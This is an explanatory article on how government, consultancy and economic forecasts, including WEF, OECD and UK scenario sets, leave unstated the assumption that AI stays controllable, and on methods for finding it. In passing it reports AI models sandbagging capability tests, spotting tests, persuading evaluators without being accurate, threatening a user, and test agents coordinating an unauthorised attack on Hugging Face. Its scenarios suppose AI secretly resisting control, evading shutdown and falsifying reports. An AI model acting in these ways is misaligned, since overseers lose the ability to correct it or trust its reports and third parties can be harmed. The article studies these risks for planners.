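# Unstated assumptions that AI stays controllable in government, consultancy and economic forecasts

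## What it means to assume that AI stays controllable

Governments, consultancies and economists regularly publish studies of what artificial intelligence (AI) may do to jobs, economic growth and the balance of power between countries. They usually vary how fast the technology improves, how widely people adopt it and who gains from it. Many take for granted that advanced AI systems will go on doing what people want.

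Suppose an economist predicts that AI will take over nearly all paid work within twenty years and that most people will lose their jobs. The forecast is pessimistic for workers, but it also makes the optimistic assumption, quite possibly without the economist noticing, that AI will stay controllable. A firm replaces its staff with machines only if the machines do the work the way the firm wants, for less money, and the owners in this forecast get richer because their machines do what they want.

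The control assumption is the assumption, stated or not, that advanced AI will reliably stay under human direction. It can appear even in the work of people who worry about losing control of AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on AI risks, with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organizations. Its chapter on labor markets notes that some economists expect much lower wages and employment if AI outperforms people at nearly every task. According to the chapter, the size of the effect will depend on how broadly capable the systems become, how quickly they improve and how fast firms adopt them. This list leaves out whether the systems stay under human direction. The omission does little harm there because the preceding chapter covers loss of control, but a stand-alone jobs forecast with the same list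 would not address that possibility at all.

### Alignment, control and loss of control

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the aims its developers and users intend, and misalignment is the lack of it. Bengio and colleagues similarly define alignment as a propensity to act in line with human intentions, values or norms, and add that whether a system is aligned depends on whose intentions are meant. A system could serve its owner faithfully and still work against its customers or the wider public. For a profit forecast, it is usually enough to consider the owner's intentions.

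Misalignment can arise because developers train modern AI systems on examples and feedback, and cannot fully predict what behavior will result. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which human feedback made systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers more accurate. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent still navigated well but ignored the coin and went to the old spot, because it had learned the wrong goal.

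Control is the ability to influence a system's behavior in a desired way, including by adjusting or halting a system that acts in unwanted ways. It differs from alignment, which concerns what the system tends to do, and either can exist without the other. A misaligned system that works under tight restrictions, with people watching it and able to switch it off, is still under control. A well-aligned system that nobody could stop would not be under control, although it would serve its users for as long as it stayed aligned. A forecaster could therefore justify the control assumption by expecting researchers to solve alignment, or by expecting oversight to contain systems that remain misaligned. Evidence for one of these expectations is not necessarily evidence for the other.

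Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop AI systems. Bengio and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which the systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared definitions from laws, research papers and policy reports and found no consensus. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has a broad definition that would include a system that deviates from rules its operators set. The definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that the loss is permanent. Some researchers reserve the term for machines more intelligent than people, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine".

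Stix and colleagues then went through 130 works, extracted 12 concrete scenarios and ranked them by severity and by how hard it would be to interrupt the harm. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of that work by the organization that carried it out, sets out the three resulting degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, below the economic threshold that US agencies use to mark a national-level event.
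- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and ends in human extinction.

The middle category, a bounded loss of control, is awkward for economists because it would greatly reduce output but leave survivors and statistics offices to measure the fall. Stix and colleagues used economic impact as their proxy for severity and persistence. The possibility of extinction is therefore not a good reason to leave all loss of control out of a ten-year growth estimate.

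### Why unreliability is a different problem

Many forecasters allow for AI making mistakes or not working. Bengio and colleagues call this a reliability problem, where reliability is the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends. Their examples include legal briefs that cite nonexistent precedents and a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions.

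An economist can easily model failures like these as a cost that falls as engineers fix the faults. A system that gets one answer in ten wrong is worth less than a perfect one. Somebody has to check its work, insurers charge for the remaining risk, and cautious firms wait a few years before buying.

This accounting depends on faults staying the same while people look for them. A misaligned system might give false information, conceal what it has done or resist shutdown, and the measured error rate may then be wrong. There is already some laboratory evidence of this problem. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognize when a prompt is part of a test. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. These findings don't amount to loss of control, but they do mean that a forecaster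 cannot settle the question just by extrapolating from a reassuring test result.

The two problems are sometimes hard to tell apart. One early chatbot told a user that it could blackmail and ruin them. Nobody had intended this, and it is unclear whether such misbehavior foreshadows anything worse. A harmful bug becomes a loss of control when people can no longer step in and correct it. Apollo Research points out that an ordinary malfunction, with no misaligned goal behind it, could lead to this if the system already had enough access and authority.

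An AI's access and authority connect control to variables that forecasters already use. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for a loss of control: systems with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that provides the opportunity. The danger of an environment depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. Control therefore has more opportunities to fail in a scenario where firms quickly hand power grids, payments and AI research to autonomous systems. A forecaster who raises capability and adoption while holding control fixed is treating these variables as independent, which they probably are not.

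### How scenarios and projections carry the assumption

A scenario set is a group of contrasting stories about the future that planners write to test their plans, without claiming that any of the stories will come true. Planners often start with a question and a date, such as what a labor ministry should prepare for by 2035. They then list the forces that could affect the answer. They treat some of these as settled, such as the aging of the population, and keep them the same in every story. From the rest, they choose forces that are both important and uncertain. These are called critical uncertainties, or axes, and their values distinguish the scenarios. Two axes with two values each make a grid of four boxes. The planners write a story for each box and check which policies would work in all four.

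If the ministry builds its scenarios on the speed of AI progress and the breadth of adoption, it will get four very different worlds, from a slow one in which a few large firms use mediocre tools to a fast one in which AI does most office work. In all four, the systems do what their owners want. The finished scenarios don't show whether the planners discussed control and treated it as settled, or never raised it. Because the four worlds differ so much, a reader can easily take them for the full range of what might happen.

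To make a projection, an author takes a starting value and a rule for how it changes, then calculates a later value. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of task AI agents can complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that rate held for another 28 months, the length would double four more times, making the tasks 16 times as long. A conditional projection like this one estimates what would follow if a stated condition held, but not how likely the condition is. A forecast in the strict sense must also include that likelihood.

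A little algebra shows what goes wrong when readers confuse the two. Let *G* be the change in national income if people keep control of AI, *L* the change if they lose it, and *p* the probability that they lose it. The expected change is

(1 − *p*) × *G* + *p* × *L*.

A study that assumes AI stays controllable reports *G*, the gain in income under control. Treating *G* as the expected result assumes either that *p*, the probability of losing control, is zero or that losing control would make no difference to income. As an illustration with invented numbers, if income rises 10% under control and falls 50% without it, and the chance of losing control is one in twenty, the expected gain is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50, or 7%. The 10% projection is correct if AI stays under control, but a finance ministry that budgeted on it would overestimate the expected gain by three percentage points.

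### Argued, stated and unmentioned assumptions

Every forecaster holds something fixed, so assuming that AI stays controllable is not in itself a mistake. But readers need enough information about that assumption to judge the forecast.

Some authors argue for their assumption. Among the experts whom Bengio and colleagues cite, some think that AI systems will never develop the capabilities to escape control, and others think that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. A forecaster who expects control to be manageable could adopt either claim, and readers could then compare it with the evidence. Other authors state the assumption in a single sentence, such as "we assume that AI systems remain under human direction", without giving a reason. Readers then know that the projection is conditional and can judge for themselves how likely the condition is. If authors never mention control,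 their tables and charts might be identical to those in the other two cases, but readers cannot tell whether the authors considered the issue and set it aside or never thought of it.

A whole document may also vary whether AI stays controllable, state control as a fixed assumption, mention control but have no outcome depend on it, or leave it out.

A demand that humans keep control of AI can also be mistaken for an argument that they will. On November 30, 2026, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). He called on nations to unite urgently behind that principle, which suggests that control is not already secure. An official who cites the principle to support a growth estimate has assumed that the policy will succeed.

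### Whether AI systems are controllable in December 2026

Events of the past six months have made it harder to assume without argument that AI stays controllable. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability at OpenAI, about 1,200 AI agents that the company meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an outside evaluator, which also found that agents joined despite recognizing that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. The counts are rough because the investigators spent only six days on site and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, but that finding doesn't depend on exact counts. The UK government's AI Security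 Institute (AISI) reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that agents in one of its own tests went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. On December 2, AISI researchers published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which examines monitorability, the extent to which people or other AI systems can catch an agent doing something undesirable. They write that alignment "is not solved" and that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

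Some evidence does support the assumption that AI stays controllable. In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, partly because agents could not sustain long autonomous operations and usually failed or got caught when they misbehaved in laboratory tests. The July attack weakens the point about long operations, since the agents kept a joint project going for days. But the attack faded after many of the agents' runs ended, so it was far from a permanent loss of control and probably closest to what Apollo Research calls a deviation. AISI had restarted most of its testing by October, after its staff tightened internet access and began monitoring tests in real time. Safeguards against misuse have also improved. A UK government announcement from December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture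 yet*, said that testers needed several hours to find a general way around a model's safety rules, up from minutes one model generation earlier. However, the testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried, and a model that refuses bad requests from people does not necessarily accept correction. Bengio and colleagues also found too little evidence to say whether the abilities and tendencies of present systems would grow into a loss of control later on, and a forecast for 2035 is about those later systems.

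## How to find the assumption in a document

Authors who take human control of AI for granted often see no reason to state that assumption. Readers then have to infer it from the factors that vary between scenarios, the outcomes in the tables and the advice at the end. Military planners and intelligence analysts already have methods for finding unstated premises, and these work on AI forecasts with little adjustment.

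### Assumption-based planning and the key assumptions check

Assumption-based planning tests a finished plan by looking for assumptions that could make it fail. James Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) describes five steps. Planners first list the plan's assumptions, then pick out those that are both load-bearing (the plan's success depends heavily on them) and vulnerable (future events could overturn them). For each of these, they choose signposts, which are events that would show the assumption failing; shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold; and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

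Suppose a labor ministry plans to pay for retraining with the extra tax revenue forecast from AI. The assumption that AI stays controllable is load-bearing, because the revenue won't arrive if firms have to switch off systems they can no longer direct. A signpost might be a large firm struggling for days to stop an AI agent. The ministry could fund oversight research as a shaping action and keep enough trained staff to pay benefits by hand as a hedge.

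A newsletter essay on the method, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, repeats a test from Dewar's earlier work, under which an assumption is important if negating it would significantly change the plan. A reader can apply this test to a growth forecast by supposing that firms cannot reliably direct the AI systems behind the growth. If the figure would then be wrong, the forecast depends on AI being controllable, even if its author never considered the question.

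Competent people miss assumptions like this. In late 2000, Dewar and colleagues told the head of planning at a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to assume the economic boom would continue. He was taken aback, but agreed the company should think about a downturn. The market fell before the company had finished doing so. According to a summary of Dewar's book by RAND, a US policy research organization, many unwelcome surprises come from assumptions that leaders had forgotten they were making.

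Intelligence analysts use a similar exercise called the key assumptions check, in which they write down the premises behind a judgment, including the unstated ones, and question each one. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* recommends structured techniques like this partly because analysts work with ambiguous information and the ordinary limits of the human mind. The check suits the numbers in a forecast because it works back from a conclusion to what must be true, whereas Dewar's method starts from what somebody intends to do and so suits the recommendations.

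### Six questions for a reader

Both methods are general. For the control assumption in particular, a reader can work through these questions:

1. Is control among the factors that vary? Look at the axes of a scenario set or the parameters of a model. More autonomous AI does not count by itself, because a very autonomous system may still do exactly what its owner wants.
2. Does control get worse in any scenario, and does that change the outcome? Cross out every sentence about control and check whether any figure, or any rise or fall, would need a different explanation.
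3. Who acts in the text? In many forecasts only firms, workers and governments make choices. If AI systems act too, check whether they ever do something their owners did not want.
4. Where do the gains go? If the owners of AI collect the profits, the systems must be working for them.
5. Do the recommendations or warning signs include anything about control? Rehearsing a shutdown or counting incidents would qualify. Training workers to use AI would not.
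6. Are the caveats also in the summary? Many readers will see nothing else.

A reader should answer each question with a quotation or a page number, so that somebody else can check it.

### The four treatments of control

The answers place a document in one of four categories. The examples below are invented sentences from a jobs forecast.

| Treatment of control | What the reader finds | Example |
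|---|---|---|
| Varied | Control holds in some cases and weakens or fails in others, and the outcomes differ as a result | "If firms cannot correct their AI systems, output falls by a fifth." |
| Stated and held fixed | The author says that the results depend on control | "All figures assume that AI remains under human direction." |
| Mentioned without changing any outcome | The author raises the problem, but the results would be the same without it | "Some experts fear a loss of control. We expect growth of 4%." |
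| Absent | The author does not raise the problem | "We expect growth of 4%." |

A document belongs in the "stated" row if it says that control will hold, whether or not it gives a reason. A general disclaimer that the future is uncertain isn't enough, because readers can't tell from it what the results depend on. Long reports may need a separate answer for each main result, since one chapter can treat control seriously while another ignores it.

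A document that mentions loss of control but leaves it out of its projections may mislead readers more than one that never mentions it, because readers may reasonably assume that the projections allow for it.

### A worked example: four futures for jobs

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) is a good document to practice on, because control comes up several times and it isn't obvious at first whether it matters to the results. The Forum, best known for its annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, published the paper in January to help companies plan for 2030. It drew on workshops with corporate strategy chiefs and other experts. One axis is AI advancement, which is either exponential or incremental. The other is workforce readiness, which depends on how many workers have the skills for an AI-driven economy. Together they give four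 scenarios:

- In Supercharged Progress, AI advances fast and workers are ready. Global growth approaches 10% a year, many occupations disappear, and some workers oversee hundreds of AI agents.
- In The Age of Displacement, AI advances fast and workers are not ready. Technology takes over more than half of all tasks, and unemployment spikes.
- In Co-Pilot Economy, AI advances slowly and workers are ready. An investment bubble bursts, and most firms use AI to help their staff instead of replacing them.
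- In Stalled Progress, AI advances slowly and workers are not ready. A few firms and regions make most of the gains, and inequality widens.

The AI advancement axis covers both capability and autonomy, which rise together. The grid has no axis for control, so it doesn't distinguish a world where autonomous systems follow instructions from one where they don't.

Control gets worse in both fast scenarios. In Supercharged Progress, the Forum writes that "looming AGI risks" weigh on the long-term outlook and investor confidence. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) The Forum lists weakening control over AI agents among the top risks for that scenario. In The Age of Displacement, some businesses hand their decisions entirely to AI agents, with "limited to no oversight" from people, and governments struggle with how to keep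 democratic oversight of autonomous systems.

The outcome table has eight indicators: the benchmark scores of leading models, AI skills, labor productivity growth, unemployment, consumer confidence, the share of businesses scaling up AI agents, wage inequality and the profit margins of large US companies. Arrows show the direction each takes by 2030. No indicator measures control, for example by counting how often people failed to stop or correct a system. The Forum calls the arrows illustrative and based them partly on the scenario stories, so weaker control could still have affected them indirectly, through lower productivity or profits. But in the two stories where control weakens, productivity and profit margins both rise. Mass displacement would still explain the unemployment and the loss of consumer confidence if every sentence about AGI risk and missing oversight were deleted.

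The remark about investor confidence is the best evidence against this reading, because it describes an economic effect. But nothing in the table corresponds to it, and investment rises rapidly in the same part of the scenario. The Age of Displacement also describes economy-wide instability, which the Forum attributes to outages and to restrictions on computing power and access to AI networks. This instability comes from dependence on systems that may become unavailable, and doesn't require any system to act against its owner.

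AI systems appear to act throughout the paper, and at one point AI changes from a tool into a "core economic actor". However, the systems only take over work that businesses have given them. A possible exception is the risk of "cognitive manipulation" in The Age of Displacement, but it is unclear whether people or AI systems would do the manipulating.

The gains in that scenario go mainly to a handful of "state-like" companies that control the models, computing power and data. This frightening outcome depends on the technology doing what those companies want. Other businesses in the same scenario run on agents that hardly anyone oversees, yet the Forum describes no case in which this costs an owner money.

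The Forum ends the paper with nine "no-regret" strategies, which are supposed to help a business in any of the four scenarios. In shortened form, they are:

- start small and expand what works
- plan technology and staffing together
- put money into agentic workflows and into teamwork between people and AI
- improve the company's data and the way it manages them
- work out early which skills the company will need
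- build a culture in which people trust new technology
- expect the effects to differ between occupations and markets
- design work for several generations of employees
- work with outside partners.

Of the nine, the closest to addressing control is the advice to begin with low-risk experiments and put ethical guardrails in place, and those guardrails are meant to address bias and build accountability and trust. The Forum gives better advice earlier, but only for The Age of Displacement, where it recommends roles and decision-making frameworks "to ensure oversight and control over critical processes". The nine omit this advice, although it would be useful in every scenario where firms rely on AI agents.

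A strategy is "no-regret" only in the futures it has been tested against, and the Forum's futures vary in how fast AI advances and whether workers are ready for it. Dewar would add another by breaking a load-bearing assumption. For example, several companies might discover in 2029 that their AI purchasing agents have been falsifying reports to meet targets, and that nobody on staff can take the work back. Starting small would still look wise in that future, but heavy investment in agentic workflows might be the decision the companies regret most.

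The executive summary leaves out most of the warnings. It mentions "new risks" and governance frameworks that struggle to keep up, but not AGI, weakening control or agents without oversight. The Forum's web article on the paper, *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs*, is slightly more complete because it mentions the lack of oversight in The Age of Displacement. On its web page for the paper, the Forum says the work will help leaders "stress-test assumptions".

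The paper therefore belongs in the category "mentioned without changing any outcome". Adding the sentence "The outcomes assume that AI systems keep doing what the businesses using them want" would move it to "stated".

### Why a word search is not enough

Counting hits for "control" or "alignment" is an unreliable way to classify a document, because the words can have other meanings and relevant passages may not contain them. In the Forum's paper, "control" also appears in passages about companies controlling models, rivalry over value chains and small, controlled experiments. A search for "align" finds the advice to "align technology and talent strategies". The sentence about businesses handing decisions to agents with little oversight contains neither word. Even specialist papers can produce false hits. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and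 colleagues, 2026) uses "misalignment" for a mismatch between how exposed an industry is to AI risks and how much attention official documents give it.

Searching is still a reasonable way to collect passages for someone to read. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used it this way in *Unmitigated?*, a study of which AI risks 200 of the world's largest listed companies acknowledge in public. They searched 539 documents for 165 terms, from "reward hacking" to plain "AI". A language model then labeled the passages, and a person reviewed the evidence before deciding whether a company had acknowledged a risk.

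Of the 100 largest companies, 41 acknowledged discrimination by AI and only 2 acknowledged misalignment. Of the 13 that develop general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged discrimination and 2 acknowledged misalignment. The sample covered only listed companies, so it excluded some leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

The other 98 companies may still think misalignment is possible. Saeri and colleagues point out that a company may manage a risk without disclosing it, perhaps to keep a competitive advantage, or disclose one without doing much about it. Likewise, a forecaster may have covered control in a companion report, or an editor may have cut the paragraph, so "absent" describes the document and not the author's beliefs. The simplest way to find out what an author believes is to ask, although this may not achieve much. Saeri and colleagues found contact details for 178 of the companies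 and invited them to correct the record, and 16 responded.

### Coding policy documents at scale

The largest effort to classify AI policy documents by the risks they address uses the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts AI risks into 24 categories. The documents come from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, proposals and standards run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the researchers first compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. They then chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 950 documents, and the total has since passed 1,000.

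Hung and colleagues analyzed the 684 US federal documents in this collection that had their last major activity between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. The documents include bills that never became law, so the study measures official attention more than regulation. For each risk, a document scores 1 if it does not mention the risk, 2 if it mentions it briefly and 3 if it clearly describes measures against it. Only 38 documents, about 6%, mentioned misalignment, and 10 of those scored a 3, while 332 mentioned the security weaknesses of AI systems. No single category matches loss of control, so a reader should also check related categories, such as loss of human agency, which 64 documents mentioned, and dangerous capabilities, which 123 mentioned.

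Readers can borrow one of the scoring rules: a document that sets up governance structures counts as covering governance failure only if it describes how those structures might fail. Likewise, a forecaster who writes that humans must oversee AI has not yet considered what happens if they can't.

The language model did not always make that distinction. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project, found that the model tends to count a document as covering a risk if it contains governance-related language, so the count of 38 documents on misalignment may be too high. In its *MIT AI Governance Map*, the group says it has evaluated the method for reliability but that systematic validation is still under way.

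The three-point scale also differs from the four treatments of control. It distinguishes between laws that don't mention a risk, laws that mention it, and laws that set out detailed measures. It doesn't test whether the risk changes a projection, because laws rarely contain projections. Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, comes closer to testing whether a mention has consequences. He scored 21 governance instruments from 0 to 3, giving full marks only to texts with both provisions against a risk and a means of enforcing them. The average was 0.64. In a forecast, the equivalent of enforcement is a change in the projected result when the risk is included.

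### How far two readers agree

Judgments like these vary between people, so at least two readers should classify each document separately and then compare. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The correction for chance agreement matters when nearly every document gets the same label. Suppose two readers look at 100 forecasts, and each marks 10 as mentioning control. Both mark the same 5 and both leave 85 unmarked, so they agree on 90%. Readers assigning labels at random in the same proportions would agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Of the 15 forecasts that at least one reader marks, they agree on only 5.

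Trained coders sometimes disagree about whether a passage acknowledges any AI risk at all. When Saeri and colleagues had people independently code a sample of 500 passages for this, agreement between pairs of people (measured by kappa) ranged from 0.43 to 0.72. The study's language model agreed with the people somewhat more closely, at 0.64 to 0.88. Coders also had difficulty agreeing on which risks a passage described. For pairs of people, the number of labels both had used, divided by the number either had used, averaged between 0.48 and 0.64.

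*Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* (2024), by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, reports higher agreement on a different task. Two separate pairs of annotators applied 77 labels to 21 documents, and their agreement averaged 0.83, ranging from 0.43 to 1 across the labels. These scores use another statistic, Gwet's AC1, which adjusts for chance differently and gives higher values when one label dominates. For the invented forecasts above it would be 0.88 instead of 0.44, so the scores from the two studies are not directly comparable. AGORA's scores also don't measure the accuracy of MIT's risk labels, which a language model assigned later under different definitions.

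When there are only a few documents, a list of disagreements between readers is more useful than a statistic. Two careful readers of the Forum's paper could easily disagree about whether AGI risks that lower investor confidence count as a changed outcome. They should record both answers and the sentence they disagreed about.

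## How government scenario sets handle control

When planners choose the axes for their scenarios, they largely decide whether AI can escape human control in them. If no axis measures control, the writers have no particular reason to describe a future where control fails. Recent scenario sets from the OECD, the UK and Canada show how much this choice matters. Three of them look ahead to 2030, but they differ a lot in how much can go wrong.

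### The OECD's four speeds

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) is a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which does policy research for its mostly rich member countries. The paper, published in February 2026, doesn't represent the OECD's official views. It describes four scenarios for how capable AI might become: Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. Hobbs and colleagues consider all four plausible and give no probabilities.

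As their names suggest, the scenarios differ in how fast AI progresses. Each starts from the length of task that AI systems could complete on their own in 2025 and applies a different growth rate. If progress stalls, the length doubles once more and then stops growing. If progress slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before. If it continues, doublings come at the current rate, and if it accelerates, each takes 10% less time than the last. Starting from a doubling time of seven months, 56 months would bring 4 full doublings in the slow case, 8 in the continuing case and 15 in the accelerating case. The tasks would then be 16, 256 or about 33,000 times as long. The historical comparisons, which cover passenger aircraft, antibiotic discovery, computer chips and DNA sequencing, are also about speed.

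Each scenario also has scores for nine abilities, such as language, creativity and physical manipulation, on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The scenarios mostly describe people as help that the AI needs. If progress stalls, people have to write detailed prompts and review the results. If it slows, they define the tasks and check important decisions. If it continues, they only give high-level directions and set bounds. In Progress Accelerates, AI systems pursue broad strategic goals, which they can "reflect upon and revise if circumstances change", and collaborate with people where necessary.

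The four scenarios treat human direction as something that better AI systems can do without. None of them specifies whether people could still overrule or remove those systems, which is what a company's board would want to know about a manager who revised its strategy.

The paper also has eight variants, including one on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the most capable humans at most or all tasks. The superintelligence variant's profile contains only capability scores, which are above 5 for seven of the nine abilities and 5 for the two physical ones. Hobbs and colleagues explain what might produce such a system and how it might outperform people, but not what it would be trying to do or who could stop it. The paper includes ethics as one of six dimensions of robotic intelligence, but treats it only as an ability, and a system may be able to do the right thing without being inclined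 to.

The nine experts interviewed for the paper included people who worry about losing control of AI, among them Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report. But the eight interview questions covered how capable AI will become, how soon, and how much human involvement it will need, not whether people will still be able to correct it.

The paper is about capability, so it doesn't have to cover everything. The OECD notes on its web page that the paper contributed to the safety assessment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which has its own material on loss of control. The OECD's *AI's potential futures* introduces a separate 2024 report on risks and policies. This division is sensible, provided that readers know about it.

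However, the OECD also offers the four scenarios as "a baseline for analysing future developments and their potential impacts". A ministry that based a study of jobs on them would consider four futures, none of which has AI acting against the people using it. The OECD warns that the scenarios are not exhaustive, but the ministry couldn't tell from that warning what is missing. It would be enough to add a sentence saying that the scenarios describe what AI can do, and not whether people can direct it.

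### The UK's six uncertainties

The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wants departments to test their policies against a scenario set in which control can fail. The set, *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026), contains five scenarios that GO-Science wrote with the AI Security Institute and the UK's technology ministry. They are based on six critical uncertainties: capability, model distribution and access, security, adoption, labor displacement and global cooperation.

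Each uncertainty has a scale from 1 to 5, with ends that represent plausible extremes for 2030, not absolute limits. Even a 1 for capability means AI substantially more capable than the systems of mid-2026. This is a more realistic floor than the OECD's. In the OECD's Progress Stalls scenario, AI systems in mid-2030 can manage coding tasks that would take a person about 4 hours, but GO-Science cites METR's estimate that models had already reached about 12 hours by February 2026, the month the OECD paper came out.

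The security axis covers whether AI will "remain controllable, and act as intended" and how effectively malicious actors will exploit it. At 1 on the axis, AI systems often evade human control, and both malfunctions and malicious use are severe and widespread. At 5, AI systems act as intended and stay under control, and malfunctions and malicious use are less frequent and less severe.

The set updates GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), which the office drew up in 2023 for an international AI summit in the UK. It began with five uncertainties and two extremes for each, which gives 32 combinations. The team tested every outcome against every other and discarded combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. A scenario in which people lose control therefore had to seem plausible and coherent to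 the team, and then win experts' votes over scenarios about other harms.

For the 2026 version, GO-Science kept the uncertainties broadly the same, separated labor displacement from adoption, and rewrote all the stories. These are the new scores for capability and security, with what the stories say about control:

| Scenario | Capability | Security | Control in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 4 | Agents sometimes surprise their operators, for example by deleting emails, but little harm results |
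| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | Operators occasionally lose control, and rogue systems gather resources and evade shutdown |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | Systems generally act as intended |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | Systems generally act as intended, and people override them less and less |
| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | The leading system secretly resists control and runs critical systems |

### What the scores imply about less capable AI

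Only Take-Off has an AI system with concealed goals, which it acquired during training without its operators noticing. It sabotages work that could limit its autonomy, and hides this so well that incidents look isolated and fixes appear to work. Someone who read only this scenario closely could conclude that loss of control is a problem that arises only with superhuman AI, and that a department expecting slower progress can ignore it.

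Open Frontier contradicts that conclusion. Its AI has the lowest capability score, yet operators sometimes lose control because of misalignment, sabotage or failures that spread from one agent to another. The rogue systems coordinate vast numbers of copies and expand their capabilities over time. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, a month after GO-Science published, makes this more plausible for AI that still struggles with open-ended tasks and occasionally needs people to step in. Those agents were 2026 systems, and even AI with the lowest score is supposed to be more capable than that. Their attack eventually faded, so it supports the early part of the scenario better than the later part.

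The rogue systems in Open Frontier are easy to miss because its short summaries mention malicious use and harms that are hard to contain, but not AI that escapes its operators. Elsewhere in the executive summary, GO-Science does warn that AI operating outside human control could cause significant harm even without dramatic improvements in capability.

A bigger gap is that no scenario in the middle of the capability scale has poor control. In both scenarios where progress continues on its current path, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks, and security scores 4 or 5. GO-Science attributes the high scores to better safety work prompted by dangerous incidents in Augmented Growth, and to successful technical research in Transformation Economy. Either could happen. But in its review of the evidence, GO-Science writes that no known method reliably aligns models with what their operators intend,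 and that human-level capabilities will "likely precede robust alignment solutions". On that evidence, a scenario with the same capability and poor control seems at least as plausible as the two in the set.

GO-Science's 2023 set included a scenario called AI "Wild West", which scored 3 for capability and 2 for safety. GO-Science replaced it with Open Frontier and lowered the capability score to 1 so that the new scenario would represent a slowdown. It also merged the two older scenarios with the highest capability score, which had safety scores of 1 and 4, into Take-Off. The capability scores aren't strictly comparable, since a 1 in the new set stands for better AI than a 1 in the old one. Still, users of the new set can compare good and bad control only if progress slows. Control is good if progress continues and terrible if it takes off, even though axes should be independent of each other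 according to GO-Science's own glossary.

GO-Science recommends an exercise that could fill this gap, in which departments take a scenario and ask what happens if a policy they rely on fails. In one of its examples, AI systems pass the agreed safety checks, but the checks turn out to be inadequate because nobody can test a general system in every use. Applying this example to the Transformation Economy scenario would produce roughly the missing future, in which most businesses depend on AI workers and some of those workers have stopped following instructions.

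### One score for control and misuse

Slow Burn and Transformation Economy both score 4 for security, for nearly opposite reasons. In Slow Burn, agents still misbehave and investment cutbacks have held back safety research, but cyber defenses generally keep up with attackers. In Transformation Economy, research has made systems much better at doing what operators want, but serious malicious use persists. A policy team that compares only the scores will miss that Slow Burn needs better ways to supervise agents, while Transformation Economy needs better defenses against people who misuse AI.

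Making AI easier to control can also make misuse worse. A criminal who runs a fraud with AI agents needs them to follow instructions, so more controllable AI may be more useful to criminals. On the UK scale, however, problems with control and misuse improve or worsen together.

GO-Science's original scenario set separated safety from misuse more than the 2026 set does. In 2023, GO-Science defined its "Safety" uncertainty by whether developers could build valid and interpretable systems, how well these coped with new settings, and whether their behavior matched societal values. The effects of misuse came under a different uncertainty, on how people use AI. In 2026, GO-Science renamed the first uncertainty "Security" and made malicious use one of its four parts, alongside alignment, control and interpretability. Its only explanation is that, following comments from peer reviewers, it chose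 a title that reflects the content more clearly. One sentence in the new report still calls the uncertainty "Safety".

The new definition improves on the short one from 2023 by explicitly covering whether AI will remain controllable. But "security" commonly suggests protection from hostile people, so a busy official may think the axis is about hackers.

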